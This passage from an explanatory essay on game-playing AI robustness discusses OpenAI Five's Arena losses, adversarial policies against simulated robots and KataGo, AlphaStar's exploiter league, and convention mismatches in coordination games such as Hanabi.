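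They responded by assigning each hero at random to one or more lanes during training. A hero lost 0.15 points for every second it spent in the wrong lane, so 15 seconds there brought the same penalty as losing an outermost tower. The agents therefore had to play many games with their heroes spread out.

The researchers later trained agents with and without these assignments, found little benefit, and concluded that the assignments may not have been necessary. But this experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar opponents, because OpenAI rated its agents by having them play a fixed pool of reference agents, most of them earlier versions of Five. If practice in separate lanes mainly helped against people who refuse to fight, the ratings might not have reflected that benefit.

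The early versions that played people still put large group fights ahead of collecting resources. Berner and colleagues write that these versions fell far behind when the enemy avoided early fights. They could win in under 20 minutes with an early advantage, but they had no way to recover from a deficit, and their losses often lasted more than 45 minutes.

The paper's list of major matches shows the pattern one would expect from a team that depends on winning early fights. Up to the end of August 2018, Five won seven of these games and lost five. The wins took 22 minutes on average and the losses 44. Every win was over within 32 minutes, while the losses all lasted at least 35. In three private games against the professional team Team Secret, Five won in 17 minutes and then lost in 49 and 39. However, the opponents surrendered in five of the seven wins, which shortened those games, and they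 were not all equally strong.

### The International 2018

In August 2018, Five lost both games it played at The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship. Its opponents were paiN Gaming, a professional team from Brazil, and a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game, and that it lost to paiN because of "various high-level strategic pushes".

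According to The Wire, Five's heroes tended to stay together even when they didn't need to, which left openings that the humans exploited, although the heroes coordinated flawlessly when they had to fight as a group. The Register's *Game over, machines* reports that Five led nine kills to four early in the second game, but the humans had been collecting gold. Five later lost two towers while its heroes were fighting Roshan, a powerful monster that belongs to neither side. By the end the humans had far more gold, and they destroyed all of Five's towers.

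In Dota 2, a team can win most of the fights and still fall behind. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International 2018* explains that gold is a better measure of who is ahead than kills, because it determines how quickly a team grows stronger, and much of it comes from neutral monsters and buildings.

These reports are consistent with a weakness against split play, but they don't show that this weakness decided either game. The opponents were much better than those Five had beaten earlier that month, and a third party had chosen the heroes. Five had also trained for only six days under the courier rule used at The International, where the whole team shared one courier that the enemy could kill. Previously, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, which constantly delivered healing items and let the heroes keep attacking without returning to base. OpenAI says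 this was how Five developed its high-pressure style.

OpenAI blamed the defeats on too little training, bugs and the remaining hand-written rules, and doesn't believe the courier rule caused them. The team also made hurried changes. In the final days before the event, it repeatedly adjusted the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights. Between the two games, it reduced the intermediate rewards. Filip Wolski of OpenAI told The Register that the team hoped this would make Five concentrate more on winning.

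### The match against OG

Five won all twelve later games on the paper's list. Two wins over Team Lithium, a professional team, in October 2018 took more than 48 minutes each, so Five could now win long games. On 13 April 2019, Five beat OG, the winners of The International 2018, in two straight games, which lasted 38 and 21 minutes.

OpenAI (2019) attributes the improvement to eight times as much training compute. The version that played OG beat the version from The International in 99.9% of games, though OpenAI notes that these games used the newer version's rules, which gave it an advantage. The 99.9% figure does not measure performance against unfamiliar opponents, but the twelve wins against professionals are evidence that more self-play also helped against people.

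Five's style had also changed. Berner and colleagues write that it still relied heavily on large group battles but avoided fights and gathered resources when it was behind. The final version moved its heroes between areas of the map much more often than human players do.

OG played only two games, which left little time to look for weaknesses. Afterwards, OG's captain N0tail said in an interview that his team would win at least one game in five, and that after 50 games it would win "very very reliably". He also thought Five had weaknesses in how it handled vision, meaning which parts of the map each team can see.

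Alex Irpan, one of Raghu's co-authors on the attacker–defender game, quoted this interview on his blog and predicted that the public would soon find an out-of-distribution strategy that worked. He pointed out that visitors to an earlier event had found many tricks that beat OpenAI's one-against-one bot, even though an improved version had beaten several professionals. He expected that, with enough people trying, the number of attempts would matter more than the players' skill.

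### Four days against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against Five in an event called Arena. The event's stated purpose was to find out how far people could exploit Five or otherwise beat it reliably. People could also play alongside Five in a separate cooperative mode. During the event, players shared Five's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord.

In the competitive mode, 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against Five. Five lost 42 games, to 29 different teams, and won 99.4%, counting 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without the abandoned games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

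Neither figure is quite right. Players often quit because they were losing, so excluding all abandoned games leaves out some real wins. Others quit right after choosing heroes, before the main game began, and those games aren't evidence of how well Five played. The difference is too small to change the overall result, but it affects how to read other reports. For example, GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins and a 99.4% win rate, which come from different ways of counting.

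It took 459 games before anyone beat Five, and most of the teams that did couldn't do so regularly. According to GamesBeat, teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, only a handful won two or three in a row, and one team won ten.

Ten wins in a row are unlikely to be luck, so this team had probably found something that worked most of the time. A team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts, and one with a 24% chance about once in 1.6 million. This team accounted for nearly a quarter of Five's 42 losses.

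### How one team won ten in a row

According to ONE Esports, which doesn't name the team, the players consistently split-pushed, each working in one of the three lanes and avoiding team fights. They also cut creeps to keep Five's creeps from reaching the team's base. Without creeps, Five's heroes couldn't get past the backdoor protection, no matter how many attacked together.

The team also made its heroes invisible, which let them escape ambushes or attack a building and get away. Five had not yet learned to deal with this properly. Once Five's Ancient was open to attack, the players quickly destroyed it with items they had bought for damaging buildings. ONE Esports says Five reacted too slowly to defend it.

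When players spread out, five enemies can catch one of them alone, but invisibility helps that player escape. Spreading out also leaves few players to defend the team's own buildings, which creep cutting makes harder to destroy. Because the game ends when an Ancient is destroyed, the team didn't need to win a large fight at the end.

This account comes from one news report, with no interviews or game recordings to back it up, but it can be partly checked against the developers' answers to questions on Reddit. nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, started the session while Arena was still open. The developers confirmed that Five had discovered the five-hero push through self-play and that hand-written rules controlled its purchases. When a player mentioned Five's problems with invisibility, a developer replied that the team had tried to make such skills easier to learn by varying the training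 games. These answers make the method plausible but don't confirm that the ten wins happened this way.

### Why the method worked

Inexperience is probably part of the explanation. If copies of Five rarely combined split-pushing, creep cutting and invisibility, training rarely corrected their responses to that combination. Five's June 2018 matches against people had excluded invisibility.

But Five had some experience with heroes spreading out. The random lane assignments kept heroes apart in many training games, and the final version often moved them around the map. One developer wrote on Reddit that Five had learned to move heroes between lanes early in the game more easily than the team expected. Perhaps Five could handle an enemy in another lane, but not several enemies who kept disappearing and avoided fights.

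The same developer wrote that Five greatly undervalued the five-hero push against humans because it had only played against itself. A copy of Five defends against that push much better than people do. This supports the idea that self-play fitted Five's judgement to its own copies. But it doesn't explain the ten losses, because a team that undervalues grouping should group too little rather than too much.

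The hand-written rules may also have contributed. Players usually need special items to reveal invisible heroes, and the network had no control over buying them. nadipity confirmed that a script determined when to buy wards, items that players place on the map to see the area around them. The network controlled where to place them, and another developer said it was much worse at this than expected. Poor vision is especially harmful against split play because the defenders need to know where the missing enemies have gone.

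According to ONE Esports, Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but only a handicap. He said Five could still learn many things, including how to handle invisibility. He may be right that it could learn to respond to an invisible hero, but a network can't learn to buy the necessary items if it doesn't control its purchases. Some of the failure may therefore come from the program's design and not from self-play.

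The players who beat Five were also very good. GamesBeat reports that their average matchmaking rating, the game's measure of skill, was 6,500. OpenAI puts a rating of about 5,000 at the 95th percentile. The first team to win, Alpha Red from Thailand, was a professional team. An ordinary team might not have been able to carry out the method even after reading about it.

Even so, skill alone can't explain the ten straight wins, because Five had beaten OG and several other professional teams. A team that beats Five ten times in a row but would lose to OG is exploiting a weakness in Five rather than simply being stronger. The comparison is incomplete, though, because nobody knows the ten-win team's record against OG, and OG had no time to develop its own method for beating Five.

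Finally, Five didn't learn from its defeats. OpenAI had frozen the weights a few days before Arena. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that everyone therefore played the same version, and teams could repeat whatever had worked. A human team that lost three games to split-pushing would probably try something else in the fourth. Packt Hub (2019) quotes a tweet that compares Five to an insect, which can handle unexpected events by instinct but can't learn new skills quickly.

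Freezing the weights helps explain why the method kept working, though not why it worked the first time. But leaving the learning switched on would have made almost no difference, because the Arena games would have been averaged with millions of games between copies of the AI. David Farhi of OpenAI said on Reddit that the Arena games played by then amounted to less play than about one minute of training.

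OpenAI could have separated these explanations with the retraining test described earlier, adding some split-pushing teams to training and holding others back. Berner and colleagues report no such test, but they did train a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch by self-play. Rerun beat the final version of Five in more than 98% of games. It is unknown whether it could also have beaten the split-pushing team.

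### Was Five exploitable?

OpenAI's Brockman told GamesBeat after Arena that the Dota community had worked together to catalogue Five's weaknesses, but that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that affect bots with human-written strategies. He took this as a reason to be more confident that future AI systems could be made robust.

The results support the narrower claim. If someone had found an easy trick, it would have spread within hours and Five's losses would have risen sharply. WIN.gg reports that three teams had won after the first 1,000 games. That leaves 26 of the 29 winning teams for the remaining 6,257 games, or about four per thousand. (WIN.gg treats the number of wins as the number of winning teams, so the three may be games. In that case the rate roughly doubled, to six losses per thousand games, which is still very low.)

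The broader claim is harder to accept, because a method that only skilled players can use is still an exploit. One team apparently used it to beat Five regularly, even though Five won about 99% of its games overall. That win rate is an average over the teams that happened to play, most of which had no special plan. Four days of public play can only give a lower limit on how exploitable Five is, and the ten losses suggest that this limit is high. A program trained solely to beat Five might have found a more reliable method, or one that needed less skill.

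### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

Three months earlier, in January 2019, another professional had used split play against AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a game in which each player builds a base and commands a whole army. Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish professional who plays as MaNa, had lost to AlphaStar five games to none in private matches. He then played it once more, live, and won.

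MaNa loaded a few strong units into a flying transport and dropped them in AlphaStar's base while its army was on the way to attack him. When the army turned back, he picked up his units and flew away. When it set out again, he returned. AlphaStar kept turning its large army around to deal with these few units, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger army and win. Leaving part of its army at home would probably have been a better response.

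AlphaStar learned from human games and then through league training, rather than by plain self-play. One network commanded its whole army, so it didn't have Five's problem of coordinating five separate controllers. Split play still worked against it in this game.

A single game is weak evidence, however. In the live game, MaNa played a new AlphaStar prototype that had trained for only about a week and had to move a camera around the map to see details, as a human player does. He may have won partly because this version was weaker than the one that had won in private.

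The two programs also seem to have failed in different ways. If ONE Esports is right, Five didn't react enough when opponents attacked its Ancient. AlphaStar reacted to every attack with nearly all its units. A program defending against split play has to decide how many units to send back, and it can send too few or too many.

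## Opponents trained to find a policy's weaknesses

In OpenAI's Arena, members of the public looked for Five's weaknesses. Researchers can also train a program to look for a policy's weaknesses. The agent that won 90.5% of its games against DORA was an adversarial policy, an opponent trained only to beat one fixed policy. Researchers call the fixed policy the victim.

Adversarial policies have beaten self-play programs in simulated sports and in Go, including a Go program far stronger than any human.

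### Training against a frozen victim

To train an adversarial policy, researchers freeze the victim's weights and have a new network play many games against it. The new network receives a positive reward for winning and a negative one otherwise. It is not rewarded for playing well in any other sense or for being able to beat other players.

Freezing the victim's policy simplifies training because the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment and learn through ordinary single-player reinforcement learning. This requires observing how the victim responds, but not access to its weights.

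With enough computing power, this method could produce a player that is better overall, so an adversary is most informative about the victim's weaknesses when it took little computing power to train and loses to players the victim beats.

### Average case and worst case

Let W(a, b) be policy a's win rate against opponent b, and let D(b) be the share of a's games that are against b. Then

average-case win rate = Σ_b D(b) · W(a, b)

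worst-case win rate = the smallest W(a, b) over all opponents b

D appears only in the first line. The average depends on who happens to play, and the worst case doesn't.

Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary players but only 10% against players who know a certain trick. If one opponent in a hundred knows the trick, the program still wins 98.1% of its games, and an evaluator might never notice a problem. If half of them know it, the program wins 54.5%. In both cases, its worst-case win rate is at most 10%. In a symmetric game that scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1, its exploitability is therefore at least 0.8, out of a maximum of 1.

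A 99% win rate is therefore compatible with very high exploitability. Five's record in Arena may be a case of this.

### Robots that fall over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) trained adversaries to attack policies for simulated robots, which other researchers had trained by self-play against random older versions of their opponents. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a human-shaped runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The other games were a penalty shootout and two kinds of sumo wrestling. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps, and each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% of its victim's total.

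In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker that came with the game won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then tested a runner that couldn't see its opponent. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value typical of the start of a game. Against the normal blocker, this runner lost 78% of its games, up from 47% when it could see. Against the adversary, it won 99%. The adversary had evidently been winning through the effect of its posture on the runner's network, rather than by physically getting in the way.

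Taking a policy out of distribution is often not enough to make it fail. Gleave and colleagues tested victims against opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, though they won as many as 30% to 50% in the penalty shootout. Yet under a statistical model of the victim's internal activity, random opponents were almost as unusual as adversarial ones. Through training, the adversary had found unusual situations that the victim handled badly, among many that it handled well.

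The attack worked less well elsewhere. A sumo wrestler loses if it falls, so the adversary in sumo between human-shaped robots learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents. The attack also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an adversary has less influence when fewer numbers describe its position (15 for the four-legged robot and 24 for the human-shaped one). That fits the results, but a four-legged robot is probably also harder to topple.

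They also tried to defend the runner by training it further against the adversary. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, although the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the extra training. The researchers then trained new adversaries against the improved runners. These won at least as often as the original adversary had, but by a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over them.

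### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots were not very good at their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether a stronger policy would have similar weaknesses, using KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They score by surrounding territory, and they capture an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it.

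KataGo learned by self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches. With one visit, it plays directly from the network at about the level of a top professional, and with 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best humans.

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they couldn't see its weights. A normal self-play program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does, whereas the adversary ran KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's moves. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to full-strength KataGo and learn slowly, it started against early, weak versions. It moved on to a stronger version each time it won more than half of its games, and later faced versions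 that searched more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this. It secured one corner and left some stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and under the computer scoring rules KataGo received nothing for the area containing those stones. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

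This weakness was easy to fix. The researchers stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the fixed version. They then repeated the attack on that version and got a second adversary, which played very differently.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing fix | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
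| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but not enough to be a practical defence. A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware.

The second adversary got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo's network misjudged these rings so badly that it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

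Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version that took 7.6% won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat.

The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs shouldn't win any games against such programs.

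Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to build and capture the rings without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people later used the method against several other programs.

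### What carries over to team games

Go has one player on each side, no hidden information and plenty of time to think. KataGo had no teammates, so its defeats are not evidence about coordination, and its weakness with rings is specific to Go. The method used to train its opponents carries over to other settings, because it needs only a fixed victim and many games. So does the finding that a policy can be far better than any human and still lose most games to an opponent that knows its weakness.

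Attacking a team may be harder, though. If a separate controller runs each attacker, the attackers have to learn to coordinate. They may get stuck with a poor strategy because none of them gains by changing alone, which is also what kept Five's heroes grouped together. A failed attack on a team is weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack on a Go program, because the attackers might not have learned to work together.

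### Searching for positions instead of opponents

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) avoided this difficulty by searching for starting positions in which a team plays badly. They tested the method, called MADRID, on TiZero, a team that learned to play simulated football through self-play and a hand-designed series of lessons. Its training took 45 days on a large computing system. Each side has ten learned players, and the game controls the goalkeepers.

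MADRID needs other teams to compare with TiZero. The researchers used 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots supplied with the game. For a starting position θ and a comparison team R, they calculated

regret = V_θ(R, TiZero) − V_θ(TiZero, TiZero)

where V is 1 if the first team scores the next goal, −1 if the second team does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 time steps. (A full game has 3,000.) A positive regret means that R did better against TiZero from that position than TiZero did against itself. The true regret would use the best possible team instead of R, so this figure is a lower bound, apart from the effects of chance.

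The search divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each starting position to the cell containing the ball. It keeps one position per cell for each comparison team. It repeatedly picks a stored position, shifts the players and the ball slightly at random, and measures the regret over four repetitions. The new position replaces the one stored in its cell if its regret is higher. Keeping one position per cell prevents the search from finding the same mistake over and over.

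TiZero did slightly better than the comparison teams on random starting positions. But a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero on about 90% of the positions that MADRID found. The comparison team scored against TiZero within 128 steps in roughly 70% of trials on these positions.

Some of the mistakes were basic. TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, and in some positions its players shot into their own goal. They took shots from narrow angles when moving towards the centre would have been better, and they didn't pass to teammates with a better chance of scoring, although even the simple bots made such passes.

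The 90% is a share of positions selected because TiZero did badly in them, so it does not measure how often TiZero makes mistakes in a normal match. Some of these positions may have scored high by luck, since four repetitions are few in a game with random outcomes. The search can also place players anywhere, including in arrangements that might never occur in a match. To exploit most of these mistakes, an opponent would first have to steer the game into the right position.

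One of TiZero's weaknesses could matter even in an ordinary match, because any opponent can choose to run slowly. TiZero's players always sprint, and they defend by blocking an opponent's path instead of tackling. In one example, an attacker ran slowly past three defenders and scored. This suggests that TiZero rarely met slow attackers in training, since it played against copies of itself that always sprint.

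### AlphaStar's league

Researchers can train a policy against opponents that have learned to find its weaknesses. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe doing this for AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Many StarCraft II strategies beat some strategies and lose to others. DeepMind (2019) compares training against weakness-finding opponents to practising with friends who try to expose a player's flaws rather than beat everyone.

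The league contained three types of agent, all of which started from a network that imitated human games:

- Main agents learn to beat every player in the league. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players of all kinds. The remaining 15% were against past main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters, if there were any.
- Main exploiters train only against the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the program added a frozen copy to the league and reset the exploiter to the imitation network so that it could look for something new.
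- League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. They train against all past players, and after saving a copy the program reset them with a probability of 25%.

The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of StarCraft II's three playable races. It grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

With so many past players, choosing opponents evenly would waste most games on easy ones. If w_B is the learner's win rate against player B, the program instead chose B with probability

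f(w_B) / Σ_C f(w_C), where f(w) = (1 − w)^p

and p is a positive number that sets how strongly to favour hard opponents. With p = 2, suppose the learner wins 100%, 90% and 50% of its games against three past players. It then never plays the first, plays the second about 4% of the time and plays the third about 96% of the time. This matters for exploiters because their strategies are rare. A main agent that lost to one exploiter and beat hundreds of other players would have an excellent average, and with evenly chosen opponents it would hardly ever practise against the exploiter.

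A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games would learn little from playing only the current main agents. It therefore plays half of its games against their past versions, weighting each by f(w) = w(1 − w), where w is its chance of beating that version. This favours opponents that it beats about half the time.

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this system by removing them in shorter training runs on one map with one race. The table gives the Elo rating of the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. Relative population performance compares whole leagues, with each league playing its least exploitable mixture of players.

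| Agents in the league | Elo of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter raised Elo. But the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full league, so a league with exploiters had practised against similar players. Only part of the Elo gain therefore reflects better play against unfamiliar kinds of opponent.

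Another comparison used main agents only. Plain self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, close to the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and hard past opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the mixture.

Human games raised AlphaStar's rating much more than exploiters did. The rating was 149 without any human data, compared with 1,540 when the agents first imitated human games and were then penalized for departing from them and rewarded for following human strategies. Much of AlphaStar's variety may have come from people, and the exploiters might have found fewer weaknesses if they had started from random play.

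The best evidence about unfamiliar opponents comes from 17 test agents that the researchers kept out of the league, each trained to follow a particular strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. The main agents did better against these test agents as training went on. The main exploiters became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents were getting harder to exploit.

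AlphaStar then played people online and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't plan for it or study it over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how far people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. MaNa's win by split play came against an early prototype, so it doesn't show how exploitable the later version was either.

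A league protects its main agents only against weaknesses that its exploiters find. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues gave each exploiter a goal to pursue and report that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

### Trying to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began a simpler defence, starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring was already forming. Wang and colleagues found that the old adversary won none of 50 games against a later version, even when that version used only 32 visits. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

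*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others more thoroughly. The first systems attacked were newer versions of KataGo that had kept training with rings.

The next defence was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo still played 82% of its games against itself to keep its general strength.

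The last defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network learns to judge from local patterns whether a group of stones is safe, and that this fails for large rings. The researchers therefore trained a new program by self-play with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits.

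| Defence | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 version | Ring attack with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
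| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the attack without rings, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't recapture, because a rule of Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This revived a group of stones that the adversary had lost. KataGo had trained with that rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

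None of the three defences stopped new adversaries from winning often, but they had some effect. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and the separately trained adversary almost never won once KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. The original KataGo had lost 97% of games with that much search.

The nine-round experiment is the closest of the three to league training, and its failure shows how narrowly KataGo learned. Every adversary used rings, which differed in size, location and the stones inside. KataGo learned to handle each version and then lost to the next, although Tseng and colleagues report that these differences hardly matter to a human defender.

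The computing needed to find attacks also limited the experiment, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defences against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, which would require a way to produce attacks with less computing.

The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because training only against opponents that evaluate groups the same way rarely exposes errors in that evaluation. This is plausible, but they didn't test an equally strong program trained by another method. Something more general about how neural networks learn could also explain the results.

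### Do such opponents matter for ordinary play?

One objection is that nobody plays like these adversaries. The one that beat KataGo needed about a million games and constant access to its network. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. For someone who wants a strong practice partner, a program's average performance is a better guide than its worst. The objection is even stronger for the robots' contorted positions and for football positions that might never come up in a match.

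But a weakness that is hard to find can be easy to use. It took a trained adversary to find the weakness with rings, and Pelrine then used it without a computer. The rings had been absent from ordinary play only because nobody knew about them. After the method became public, online players found new kinds of ring positions, which KataGo's developer added to its training.

People can sometimes find a policy's weaknesses without training an adversary. Arena's players had no access to Five's network and no program to search for weaknesses, yet one team apparently found a way to beat Five ten times in a row. A trained adversary may find such a method sooner, or find one that people would have missed.

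How much the worst case matters therefore depends on how people will use the program. It matters little if opponents are casual and never play the same program twice, but a great deal if they gain from winning, can play as often as they like and can share what worked while the program's weights stay fixed.

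## Teammates who follow different conventions

A trained attacker beats a policy by finding something the policy does badly, but two teammates can fail together even when neither does anything badly, because each has learned its part of a different solution.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots that avoid a collision if both swerve right or both swerve left. Each self-play run settles on one of these at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time. Swerving right is a convention, an arbitrary way of acting that works only if the other robot follows it too. More training wouldn't help, because a robot that swerves right already gets the best possible score with a copy of itself.

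MacQueen and Wright reduce the problem to a game with two actions, a and b, in which both players score 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Players from different equilibria can fail together, like the cooks in the invented kitchen, because one may always choose a while the other always chooses b. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game.

### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses a game with ten levers to illustrate the problem. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

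A self-play agent learns to choose one of the 1-point levers and scores 1 when paired with a copy of itself. Agents from separate training runs choose the same lever one time in nine, so they score about 0.11 on average.

The 0.9 lever is worth less, but it is the only one that strangers can single out, because the other nine differ only in their arbitrary labels. Two players who both reason this way choose it and score 0.9. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, strangers could only choose at random and would average 0.1, so reducing the value of one lever multiplies their average score by nine.

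This reasoning assumes that the partner reasons the same way. The 0.9 lever always scores 0 with a self-play agent as partner. Treutlein and colleagues use this difference between partners to distinguish two research problems. In zero-shot coordination, as they use the term, every player has prepared to cooperate with strangers, and the best choice is the 0.9 lever. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins whatever team it finds. If that team consists of self-play agents, the best choice is one of the 1-point levers, which scores 0.11 on average.

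If a share p of possible partners choose the 0.9 lever and the rest are self-play agents, the 0.9 lever is the better choice when

0.9p > (1 − p)/9

which is true when p is above about 11%. An agent designed for strangers therefore doesn't need most of them to reason as it does, at least in this game.

### How Hanabi works

Much of the research on conventions uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a test for AI in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019). The 50 cards come in five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The team tries to stack each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point for each card stacked, up to 25.

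Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player does one of the following:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all of one teammate's cards that match it. This uses up one of the team's eight hint tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card, with or without knowing what it is. If it is the next card its colour needs, it goes on the stack. Otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

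Under the official rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify the colour and rank of every card it needs. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If the red stack is empty and someone points out a teammate's only red card, the teammate can guess that it is a 1, because there would be little reason to mention it otherwise.

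Experienced players take this further with a move called the finesse. Anna tells Carl that he has a 2. It is a red 2, which nobody can play yet, but Carl is likely to assume it is playable. Ben, whose turn comes before Carl's, can see the red 2 and wonders why Anna would mislead Carl. The only sensible explanation is that Ben holds the red 1, probably as his newest card, so he plays that card. Carl can then play his 2, so one hint leads to two successful plays.

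### Private signals

People can often work out a finesse by assuming the hint had a purpose. Agents trained by self-play also attach extra meaning to hints, but their partners may have no way to work it out. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a blue hint that means "play your first card from the left".

Such a signal can start by accident. Suppose that early in training, an agent happens to play its first card slightly more often after a blue hint. Giving a blue hint when that card is playable then earns slightly more reward, so agents learn to do it, which makes playing the first card after a blue hint more rewarding. With another random seed, the same might happen with red hints and the third card.

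Once both copies rely on a signal, it is hard to replace through training. If one player changes what a hint means while the partner still uses the old meaning, the team's score drops. Bard and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually tries changing one action at a time, which can misjudge a new signal because its value depends on everything else the players do.

"The Hanabi Challenge" describes 50 two-player teams trained independently with a method called ACHA. The ten best agents were then paired with each other for 1,000 games per pair. Each scored 20 or more when playing with itself but far less with the others, and some scored almost nothing with any other partner. One agent used colour hints to signal that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. The official scoring exaggerates the failure somewhat, because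 a team that plays ten cards correctly and then loses its last life still scores 0.

Separate training runs don't always produce incompatible signals. Bard and colleagues also trained agents with a method called Rainbow, and these agents learned nearly the same strategy in every run. They mostly hinted ranks, usually to signal that the newest card was playable. The researchers suggest that the strategies were so similar because the agents remembered only the last action, which left fewer possible strategies, and because every run started from similar estimates. When playing with copies of themselves, the best Rainbow agent scored 20.64 and the best ACHA agent scored 22.73, but the Rainbow agent had trained for far fewer steps.

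### Other-Play

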